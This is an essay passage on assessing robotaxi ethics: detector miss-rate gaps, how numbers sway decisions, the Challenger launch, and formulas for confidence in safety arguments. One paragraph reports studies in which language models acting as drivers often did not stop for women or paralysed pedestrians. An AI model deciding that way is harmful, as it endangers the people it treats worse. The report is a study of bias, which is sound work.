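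A human inspector would face the same problem as the robot, because the formula doesn't depend on who makes the prediction. But the base rates may be wrong. If inspectors have checked students more often in the past, the records will show more fare-dodging among students even if students dodge no more fares than commuters do. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar criticism of COMPAS, which counts arrests as if they were crimes. An apparent conflict between fairness criteria may therefore come from how the data was collected.

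If the base rates really differ, somebody has to choose which rates should be equal. That choice depends partly on what happens to people after the robot flags them, which the formula doesn't include. Honest students can't complain much about a rate of 8.6% if they only have to show a ticket on their phone, but they have a serious complaint if the inspector takes them aside in front of their classmates and they miss the train.

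### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

Researchers who study driverless cars mostly avoid this conflict. A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in camera images. As Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a false detection, such as a lamp post mistaken for a pedestrian, can't be assigned to a group by age or sex because no person is there. Researchers therefore compare miss rates, the share of pedestrians in each group that the detector misses. They often call the difference between two groups' miss rates the "equal opportunity difference".

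Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections (*Unveiling the Blind Spots*, 2023, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*). They labelled pedestrians by hand as male or female and as adults or children, and used existing labels for skin tone. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The average gaps between women and men (1.19 points) and between people with dark and light skin (0.44 points) were not statistically significant.

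The skin tone figure changed a great deal between versions of the study. An earlier version reported a gap of 7.52 points and warned of significantly higher risks for dark-skinned pedestrians. Nearly all of that gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 31 and 28 points. The other six averaged about a quarter of a point. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had exactly the same miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, which is odd for two different programs. Their large gaps do not appear in the later version.

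Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had also found a disparity by skin tone in one of the same image collections, and neither time of day nor hidden body parts explained it. So the evidence on skin tone is mixed. The evidence on age is much firmer, because every detector that Li and colleagues tested missed more children than adults. The gap remained when they reduced the number of adults in the sample to a fifth. They think the main cause is size, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small figures.

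The overall gap of 20.14 points between the miss rates for children and adults is smaller than the gap by day (22.45 points) or at night (25.48 points). This is because detectors miss more people of all ages at night, and a larger share of the adults than of the children appeared in night-time images. The one collection taken entirely at night contained 21% of all the labelled adults but only 12% of the labelled children. Darkness therefore raised the adults' overall miss rate by more, which made the detectors look fairer overall than they were either by day or at night.

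A detector can have a small gap and still perform badly. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the detector Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. Another detector, CSP, missed about 37% of adults and 50% of children, a gap of 13 points. CSP is fairer by the standard metric, but Faster R-CNN is safer for children as well as adults because it misses fewer of both. The levelling-down objection applies here too. A council that wanted to protect children would do better to set a maximum miss rate for children than a maximum gap.

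Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead of age or sex. They ran eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. The side view matters because people seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car. Both gaps stayed in the same direction when the researchers left out pedestrians who appeared smaller in the images, so distance alone doesn't explain them.

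The size of a gap also depends on the confidence threshold. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose the minimum score for a box to count. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 for a detector called F2DNet, the gap between people with their legs together and people in mid-stride grew from 2.9 to 10.8 points. An assurance case that reports a gap without the threshold therefore omits a setting that can more than triple the gap.

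Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that detectors miss people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, by 4.9 points, and they count this as a bias too. They use the same formula as for children, but it may not measure the same concept. Someone with straight elbows may bend them a minute later, so the disadvantage doesn't stay with anyone for long, whereas a child has the disadvantage in front of every car for years. Both gaps matter for safety, but it seems a stretch to call the one about elbows unfair unless some group of people tends to hold its arms that way.

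### From a missed detection to an unfair risk

These studies measure how often software overlooks people in still images, not how often a car hits them. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It first detects an adult at 40 metres, but a child only at 25. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car needs 15 metres to stop and hits neither. At 15 metres per second, it needs 30 metres, so it stops for the adult but hits the child at about 7 metres per second, which could kill the child. The harm caused by the same detection gap therefore depends on how fast the car is travelling.

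A moving car's detector also processes more than one image of each person. If the images were independent, a detector that misses 44% of children and 24% of adults would miss a child in five images running about 1.6% of the time, and an adult about 0.08% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to less than two, but a child would be about twenty times as likely as an adult to go undetected, compared with about twice as likely in a single image. The images are not independent, however. If the detector misses a child because she is small, it may well miss her again a tenth of a second later, so extra images will help much less.

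The risk to each group also depends on how often its members are near the car. Hundreds of children may cross outside a school in the afternoon, while few walk along a ring road at midnight. A car may also have radar or other sensors that detect people the camera software misses. The developers would need to account for all these factors before using a miss rate to argue that risk is shared fairly. Injury rates for each group would measure this more directly, but researchers can collect them only after people have been hurt.

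A car can also treat pedestrians unfairly after it has detected all of them. Some researchers want to use general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would stop for different pedestrians in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They gave the models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes in which somebody was about to cross, then repeated each one with an added detail about the person. Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of cases when the description didn't give the pedestrian's sex, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 did much better, but it also stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians (95%) than for those with any other description in the disability category (at least 99.6%).

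Most of the models were small enough to run in a car, but no car was involved, so these percentages don't predict what would happen on a road. They do show that equal miss rates would not be enough, because even if the detector never missed a paralysed pedestrian, the next piece of software could still decide not to stop for her.

Changing one detail at a time works well for sex or religion, but it has the same problem with age as Rushby's test for bias, because a car should sometimes take more care around children. *VLM-VPI* (2026) reports simulations in which a larger safety factor made a car react earlier to a pedestrian. When the factor was the same for everyone, the car came within two seconds of hitting a child 10 times and an older person 11 times. When it was 1.4 for children and 1.2 for older people, the counts fell to 4 and 5. These counts are small, but they are some evidence that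 treating everyone identically can leave some people at greater risk.

### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni's *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) raises a more radical objection to measuring ethics, arguing that nobody can develop a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a system's answers with the correct ones. For a pedestrian detector, the correct answer depends on whether somebody is standing there. For many ethical questions, people disagree about which answer is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether any answer is correct for everyone. The designers of an ethics benchmark would have to use their own values, and a high score would show only that the system agreed with them. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer people to talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because people would then naturally ask whose values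 they are.

This is a good argument against a single score for ethics, and it applies to the readiness levels that DARPA wanted for autonomous weapons. It is weaker against narrower metrics. A council could announce that it wants robotaxis to fail to detect no more than 1% of children at 30 metres, and testers could check whether they meet that standard. The result would measure agreement with the council's stated values, not with ethics as such. LaCroix and Luccioni could presumably accept that.

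An imperfect metric can also reveal a wrong. People don't need a complete theory of fairness to worry about software that misses 44% of children, or about a car that won't stop for someone who is paralysed. A utilitarian and a contractualist would both object, though for different reasons. But they could object to the misses only after someone had counted them, and discussion without testing would probably not have revealed that the gap in pedestrian detection was much larger for age than for sex.

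This reply works better for bad results than for good ones. If a test finds that a car treats one group much worse than another, it has found a possible wrong, even if it leaves out most of what matters ethically. Finding no difference removes only one reason for doubt, because the car may still be unfair to a group that nobody tested or in a way that nobody measured. In an assurance case, fairness metrics are therefore often more useful as defeaters, or reasons to doubt that the service shares risks fairly, than as support for that claim. The developers can still answer a defeater, for example by showing that the car detects every child early enough to stop.

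### Privacy and autonomy

Fairness is often easier to measure than privacy or autonomy because it usually involves a comparison. Researchers can apply the same rough measure to two groups and look for a difference. But to judge whether a robotaxi service respects its passengers' privacy, a council has to know how much privacy passengers have and how much they ought to have, and it may have no other group to compare them with.

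Parts of privacy are nevertheless easy to measure, such as how many days the company keeps its cabin videos and how many employees can watch them. For published statistics, computer scientists have an exact measure called differential privacy. The company adds random noise to its figures so that including or removing one passenger's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the company chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an outsider can learn very little about whether a particular passenger was in the data. But this guarantee covers only what people can infer from the statistics, so it doesn't protect a passenger from an employee who watches a video of her crying on the way home.

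Autonomy is similar. An engineer can test whether the stop button works and how long the car takes to stop, but how often passengers press the button is harder to interpret. If few do, they may be happy with the ride, they may not have noticed the button, or they may avoid it because it once left them on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The count would be reliable but identical in all three cases, so the company would have to ask its passengers which one was true. A broken button is more informative than a low count because it shows that passengers lack a control the company promised them.

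For privacy and autonomy too, it is easier to detect a failure than to measure success. Measuring fairness can also intrude on privacy, because somebody has to label strangers in street images by age, sex or skin tone to compare miss rates. Li and colleagues left out disability and nationality because annotators can't identify them consistently from a car's camera. Yoldas and colleagues had to drop GPT-4o from their image tests because it refused to guess pedestrians' ethnicity and other personal characteristics, and they note that auditors may have to bypass such protections to check for bias. A pedestrian could reasonably object to a car company guessing her religion, even for a fairness test. But if nobody records which pedestrians use wheelchairs, nobody can find out whether the cars miss them more often.

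## Whether numbers displace reasoning

Even if a council has a metric that accurately measures how evenly the robotaxis share their risks, it could make a worse decision with the metric than without it if the number drew attention away from objections made in words. Ibrahim Habli told the York workshop that "once a quantitative measure is out, the qualitative argument is lost." He works on safety cases, so his remark is testimony from practice, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or why. People might give an accurate number too much weight, or the number might stop being accurate because people are trying to improve the score. In the second case, reading the argument more carefully won't help.

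### Choosing between a number and a description

Experimental evidence suggests that people give numbers too much weight. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, people chose between Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and had a rating of five, and Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and had a rating of three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew the possible range of prices and ratings, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for $100.

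When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% chose the better hotel, and when the prices were numbers, only 33.0% did. Chang and colleagues call this shift "quantification fixation", and they found it in many other choices:

| Option chosen | Participants | Its advantage shown as a number | Its disadvantage shown as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
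| Conference venue with the better transport score | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker with the better maths score, for real money | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity, in a representative US sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Cohen's *h* is a common measure of the size of such a difference. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the table, *h* ranges from about 0.25 for hiring the worker to 0.62 for the representative sample, so the effect is modest in some settings and fairly large in others.

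Another experiment tested whether numbers distort decisions in general or only when they appear beside words. Its 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the company and the other more likely to stay. When both likelihoods were given as numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer who was more likely to advance, and when both were given in words, 32.7% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancing was given as a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was.

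This result is awkward for people who want a single assurance case that uses both numbers and reasons, because combining them caused the distortion. But separating the ethics and engineering processes doesn't avoid the problem. If the engineers send the council a table of injury rates and the ethics group sends a written report, the council still has to weigh one against the other.

Chang and colleagues think that people rely on numbers because numbers are easy to compare. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a city park, one with a greater benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. With easy numbers, such as 75/100, the plan with the greater benefit got 84.1% of the votes when benefit was given in numbers and 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward numbers, such as 51/68 (the same proportion), it got 72.7% and 78.4% respectively. On these figures,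 the effect reversed slightly with awkward numbers, although Chang and colleagues describe it as weaker.

The effect was also stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers. In the representative sample, it grew by about ten percentage points with each extra point on a six-point comfort scale. People's actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. If this carries over to assurance, engineers who are comfortable with numbers may be more prone to the distortion than the residents they consult.

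People may remember the non-numerical information they neglect. In a version of the hotel experiment, participants correctly recalled 93.3% of the details they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of the other details. In a restaurant example, people were about equally likely to call cost the more important consideration whether or not it was given as a number. So people who neglect a written objection may remember it well, and may sincerely say that they took it seriously.

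### From hotels to safety cases

A council usually judges one service at a time instead of choosing between two, but that is unlikely to stop numbers from swaying its judgement. Chang and colleagues also showed people a single hotel and asked whether they would book it. When the rating was given as a number, 72.4% said they would book the more expensive Hotel Luxe, compared with 40.2% when the price was given as a number instead. The format made no clear difference for the cheaper hotel.

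There are better reasons to doubt that the results apply to safety cases. Many of the participants were online workers who earned 32 cents for a two-minute survey, whereas a safety assessor may spend months on a case and have to defend the verdict. Paying people for good decisions didn't remove the effect, but the sums were small. A field test by Chang and colleagues, using advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people they wanted. The difference was in the expected direction (48.3% against 35.6%) but fell just short of statistical significance. No other research team seems to have published a replication.

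A bigger gap is that the "qualitative" information in these experiments was usually a quantity in another form. In the promotion experiment, participants knew that "likely" meant 70%. Giving everyone the same information was a good way to isolate the effect of the format. But Habli was talking about arguments. When wheelchair users object to ramps that open into traffic, they are not putting a percentage into words.

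An argument might influence a decision less than a verbal score does, because it is even harder to compare with an injury rate. But it might also have more influence. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the story of one victim drew more sympathy than statistics about many, and councillors may remember a resident's account of being knocked out of her wheelchair longer than any figure. They also suggest that the effect could disappear or reverse in moral decisions, where people may find relying on numbers distasteful. They leave this for future research, although it matters more for ethics assurance than anything they tested.

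Researchers could test Habli's claim more directly by giving the same assurance case to two groups of experienced reviewers. One group would read that the robotaxis would injure "30% fewer pedestrians" than human drivers, and the other that they would injure "considerably fewer", with a note defining the phrase as 30%. Both groups would also read the same serious objection from wheelchair users. If more reviewers in the first group approved the service, the number would have reduced the weight they gave to the objection.

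### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The best-known case in which a number apparently displaced reasoning is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned NASA that the launch was risky. The rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold, and the engineers feared that hot gas would burn through both sets. According to *40 years after Challenger* (The Public's Radio), Thiokol's executives at first joined the engineers in recommending a delay. NASA officials, who had already delayed the launch five times, objected that the engineers couldn't prove their case.

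*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats the accident as an example of numbers suppressing judgement. On its account, the engineers had serious qualitative concerns, but managers relied on quantitative risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns. Habli described something similar.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, recalls in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He replied that he couldn't, because he had already presented all the data he had. His account suggests that his concern also had to be quantified before it could count as a reason to stop.

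The engineers had numerical data, but it was hard to interpret. In testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a witness named McDonald said NASA had found the temperature data inconclusive. The second-worst leak of gas past a seal of this kind had happened at about the highest launch temperature, which seemed to count against the theory that cold was the problem. But other data suggested the theory was right, and the planned launch was far outside the engineers' experience.

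After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission plotted heat damage to the O-rings against temperature in two ways. One plot contained only the flights with damage, and the other also included the undamaged flights, which are needed to compare rates of damage. Suppose three cold flights and three warm ones had damage. The damaged flights alone would show no pattern, but if there had been only three cold flights in total and twenty warm ones, the rate of damage would be 100% in the cold and 15% in the warmth. A better calculation could therefore have strengthened the engineers' warning, so the dispute was not simply between their judgement and their opponents' numbers.

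The burden of proof probably mattered at least as much. In an assurance case, the people who want to launch would have to support the claim that the seals will hold at the temperature forecast for the launch, and inconclusive data from warmer flights would not support it. NASA's officials instead expected the engineers to show that the seals would fail. Under that rule, an objection made without numbers will usually be overruled, whether or not the other side has any.

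The Rogers Commission also found that the decision-makers did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. It concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Since the schedule, the burden of proof and poor communication all made a launch more likely, we can't tell from one accident how much harm the numbers did on their own.

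The Nimrod review's warning about safety cases that degenerate into paperwork is weaker evidence for Habli's claim, because paperwork can consist entirely of words. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group similarly warns that people who look only for support for a claim can turn it into a self-fulfilling prophecy, and advises them to look for evidence against it as well. A team that ignored this advice could mislead an approver with prose as easily as with a failure rate.

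### When words do worse

Words can also distort decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed attack on Cuba in 1961, an assessment gave the plan a "fair chance". Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, report that people interpreted the phrase differently and that this contributed to the failure. A percentage might have been just as wrong, but readers who disagreed with it would have known that they did.

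A safety case can contain the same ambiguity. If an operator writes that the risk to pedestrians is "low", an engineer may take this to mean one injury in ten million miles, and a councillor may think nobody will get hurt. Both could approve the service and discover only after the first injury that they had understood "low" differently.

The operator could fix this by defining its words, but the definitions probably wouldn't stop people from overweighting numbers. In the conference experiment, Chang and colleagues told participants which number each word stood for ("excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3). The share choosing the venue with better transport still changed by 17 percentage points when the transport score was given as a number instead of in words.

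Unaided judgement can also change with how the same information is presented. In the hiring experiment, participants saw how two workers had done in a maths game and a game about judging angles. They then chose one worker and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. The maths score was the better guide to the trivia score, but participants relied on it less when it appeared as a bar rather than as a number, and earned 6% less as a result. A rule of hiring the worker with the higher maths score would have led to the same choice in both formats. Based on the average payments, participants following that rule would have earned about 33 cents each, compared with 28 cents for those who saw the maths score as a number and 26 cents for those who saw it as a bar.

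Psychologists have long compared statistical rules of this kind with expert judgement, and the rules often predict at least as well. This is a serious objection to having a committee estimate by discussion how many pedestrians the robotaxis will injure. A rule gives the same answer for the same data, however the data are laid out on the page.

But finding a good statistical rule requires comparing its predictions with what happened. The trivia scores were on record, and injury counts will be too, but the council will never be able to observe whether the service was ethically acceptable and check the rule against that. The research on statistical rules therefore supports using them for the predictions in an assurance case, such as the number of injuries in each district, but not for deciding whether the people in those districts have a reasonable objection.

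### When people aim at the number

In the problems discussed so far, the number was accurate but people gave it too much weight. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which the number no longer means what it used to. An approver may then read every word of the argument and still make a mistake.

Suppose a council notices that cautious robotaxis rarely brake hard, because they detect hazards and slow down early. It therefore caps hard braking at one event per thousand miles. A developer can meet the cap by improving the car's predictions, or by programming the car to brake more gently, which would make it stop later when a child runs into the road. Infrequent hard braking would then be a less reliable sign of good anticipation, since it could also result from gentler braking in emergencies.

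A safety score can mislead even if nobody games it. Suppose a developer simulates many versions of its software and releases the one with the best score. Each score combines how safe the version really is with some error in the simulator, so the version with the best score will tend to be both safer than average and helped by the error. If real safety and the error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, we should expect only half of that version's apparent advantage to be real. For example, if it seems to prevent ten more injuries than the average version, we should expect it to prevent only five more.

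The Munich trajectory planner may be a real example of Goodhart's law in autonomous driving. By its own risk estimates, it made pedestrians and cyclists much safer, but the few crashes in simulation didn't confirm this. If inaccuracies in the risk model were the main cause, the planner may have favoured paths that the model wrongly rated as safe. With so few crashes, the discrepancy could also have been due to chance.

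The obvious protection is for the council to check the system against something the developers were not trying to improve, such as hospital records of injuries or test scenarios kept secret until the software is finished. Even these lose some value if the developers see the results and adjust the software each time, so the council would have to keep replacing the scenarios.

### What an approver could do

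Protecting the council from overweighting an accurate number is harder, because some of the obvious remedies have failed in experiments. *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts"* describes an experiment in which people had to wait ten seconds before choosing and still favoured the option with the better numerical score. Giving a range instead of a single figure didn't remove the effect either. An operator that reports "between two and six injuries a year" is more honest about its uncertainty than one that reports "four", but it shouldn't expect the range to make the council give the written objections more weight.

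Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' suggestion that people who present a choice should stress the magnitude of whatever they can't quantify. An ethics group could tell the council what an objection is and that it is very serious. But this may not help. In one supplementary experiment, drawing attention to the size of the differences between two options did not weaken the effect, and 77.6% of participants already saw that the numerical and graphical differences were equal. They apparently favoured the number even though they understood the sizes.

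Using the same format for everything has better support, since the promotion experiment found no significant difference between all numbers and all words. Putting everything into numbers would require somebody to invent a score for the wheelchair users' objection, which again raises the question of whether the score measures anything. Putting everything into words is easier. The first page of the assurance case could describe the fall in injuries as "small" and the burden on wheelchair users as "severe", defining these terms where possible, with the figures on the next page. The council would lose some precision on the first page and have to watch for operators who call a large risk "moderate".

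Another remedy is to review the argument before looking at the number. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this order in Assurance 2.0, where reviewers assess the logic and the defeaters before anyone calculates a level of confidence. The order seems sensible, but Chang and colleagues didn't test whether it makes a difference, because their participants saw the numbers and the other information together. Reviewers can wait to see a confidence score, but they need evidence such as an injury rate to judge whether the argument works.

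They could still read the objections before seeing the injury figures, and write down which ones would be serious enough to stop the service and how large a fall in injuries would outweigh each of the others. This first verdict shouldn't be final, because the figures may reveal a mistake in it. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise expect that reviewers will sometimes return to the logic because of a numerical assessment. But if a council called the ramps unacceptable and then approved them after seeing that injuries would fall by 5%, it would have to explain how that reduction resolved the wheelchair users' objection.

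## Whether confidence in an argument can be calculated

Reviewers who have resolved every objection to an assurance case that they can think of may still be wrong to believe it, because the evidence may be misleading or the argument may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. Some engineers want to quantify this doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby express confidence as a subjective probability, so a reviewer with 90% confidence that a robotaxi is safe would give nine-to-one odds on the claim.

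Confidence matters because a system may be much more dangerous if the argument for its safety is wrong. Suppose a company argues that its robotaxis injure one person per million miles, and that the true rate would be 100 if the argument were wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 injuries per million miles, most of which comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 99% would cut the expected rate to about 2. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of calculation, although somebody has to guess how much harm the system would do if the argument were wrong.

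A number could also help developers match their effort to the risk. The aircraft software standard DO-178C sorts software into five levels and sets 71 objectives for the most critical. A developer who wants to do less work on less critical software could calculate how much this would reduce confidence. Reviewers could also change one input at a time to see which branches of the argument most affect the conclusion, and ask for better evidence for those branches.

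### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Most methods start with judgements about the evidence at the bottom of the argument and calculate upwards to the top claim.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which claims and pieces of evidence depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a robotaxi stops reliably for pedestrians, and the robotaxi then passes two tests in the same simulator. The reviewer is 90% sure that the simulator is realistic. If it is, a reliable car passes each test 95% of the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time. If it isn't, any car passes each test 90% of the time. After both passes, the network gives about 91% confidence that the car is reliable. Someone who treated the tests as independent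 would get more than 96%, because they would ignore that an unrealistic simulator makes both results less informative.

Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from uncertainty. For each piece of evidence, the reviewer divides a total of 1 between belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. Suppose the claim is that a hazard is sufficiently rare. The reviewer assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 based on a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause the hazard, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 based on test results. Dempster's rule multiplies each amount from the fault tree by each amount from the tests. The products for pairings that contradict each other add up to 0.19, and the rule discards them. The products for pairings that favour the claim add up to 0.66, and dividing this by the remaining 0.81 gives a combined belief of 0.815. Researchers have proposed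 many other rules for combining evidence but have not settled on one.

### NASA's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a similar method, and one used weighted averages. The proposers had mostly supported their methods with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example, changed something that ought to matter a great deal, and recalculated. They kept the original weights and formulas so that the proposers could not easily object that the method had been misapplied. They found counterexamples for nine of the proposals, and the other three had no suitable example to modify.

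One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method that Ayoub and colleagues had proposed. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. The developers have a formal proof that they eliminated each of the first 20, and every proof gets 0.8 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty. For the last hazard, they have the fault tree and test results from the previous example, with their combined belief of 0.815. The method then averages over the hazards to get belief in the claim that the developers have dealt with all of them:

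(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so the proof for hazard 20 doesn't show what it was meant to show. Belief in that claim drops to 0.05 and disbelief rises to 0.9. The average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its belief. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument still passes. Reviewers who relied on the score could approve a system with no good evidence about one of its hazards, even a potentially fatal one. In another version, all 20 proofs are sound but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows. Even this evidence of actual danger lowers belief in the top claim only to 0.777.

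Other methods failed in different ways. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% in one Bayesian network, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. One question in another method was whether there was information on the competence of the people who had compiled the list, so records showing that they were incompetent would have counted as a yes.

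A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method could still be accurate enough to be worth using, but they expect its proposers to show this. They found only two attempts to do so. In one, 31 Master's students assessed some arguments, and the method's results differed from the students' answers about as much as those answers differed from the students' own earlier ones. However, the researchers had used the same data to set up the method, and nobody knew whether the students were right. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed after a presentation agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared confidence scores with accident records. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice.

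### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two much simpler rules for Assurance 2.0. Both assume that a claim holds only if all its subclaims do. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, which is correct if the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule converts each confidence to a doubt, so 0.95 becomes 0.05, and subtracts the total doubt from 1, with a minimum of zero. It does not require independence, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances.

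| Number of subclaims, each at 0.95 | Product of confidences | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 |

Both rules are mathematically correct, but their results are so low that they are hard to use. They also penalise a company for setting out its argument in more detail. If it breaks the argument into twenty small steps instead of five large ones, it needs about 98.7% confidence in each step to match the five-step score of 0.77. In their report of December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They add that both rules largely ignore the argument's structure. The rules would treat two subclaims the same way whether they were separate reasons to believe the same thing or each covered half of what the company needs to show.

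### Different rules for different kinds of support

The new method uses a different formula depending on how the subclaims support the claim above them.

Diverse subclaims address the same concern in different ways. Suppose a developer wants to show that its software contains no unreachable code, leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss the problem is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The assumption of independence matters a lot when confidence is low. With two subclaims at 49%, the formula gives 74%, but without that assumption confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

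Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by confidence in a "sideclaim", which states the conditions for the step to work. If the developer is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. Oddly, this is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the extra evidence has reduced confidence. The developer would still have the test results if the two methods were not diverse enough, and counting those would give at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

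Partitioned subclaims each cover a different part of the problem, such as a different hazard. The formula weights the confidence in each one by its share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. But if a reviewer takes "safe" to mean that the developer has *every* hazard under control, confidence in safety can't be higher than the 80% for the weakest part. The 90.5% seems closer to the chance that the developer is prepared for whichever hazard actually arises.

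Each cumulative subclaim depends on the ones before it. Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company promises to take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack. It plans to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five, and remove the model within one more. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the product is about 22%. This result, which Bloomfield and Rushby call exact, is exact only for meeting all three deadlines. The company could take three days to detect the attack and two to revise the safety case, and still remove the model within the week.

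They recommend drawing a Bayesian network by hand for more complicated dependencies. Somebody has to classify each step first, and the classification can affect the result more than the confidence figures do. Three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of 0.997 if they are diverse, 0.85 if they cover equal parts of the problem, and 0.61 under the old product rule. A company that wanted a high score would have a reason to describe its evidence as diverse.

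### Does the new method escape the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that NASA's counterexamples don't affect their method. They are right about the counterexample involving the list of hazards. If the list's completeness is a sideclaim and confidence in the other claims is 90%, their formula gives an overall confidence of 89.9% when confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

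The new formula doesn't help with the faulty proof. If the 21 hazards have equal weight, the rule for partitioned subclaims is the same average that Ayoub and colleagues used, and it gives the same 0.765. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They argue that reviewers would never get as far as the formula, because under Assurance 2.0 they review the logic and the defeaters first, and they would not have accepted a claim at 0.05.

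But then the reviewers catch the mistake and the calculation adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to be more useful when reviewers accept one claim less firmly than the others. However, if 20 hazards have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.6, the average is 0.933 instead of 0.95, a difference few people would notice. A reviewer who read down the list would notice the 0.6 without a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the older rules as a warning sign, and the product of the confidences does react more strongly, falling from 0.34 to 0.22.

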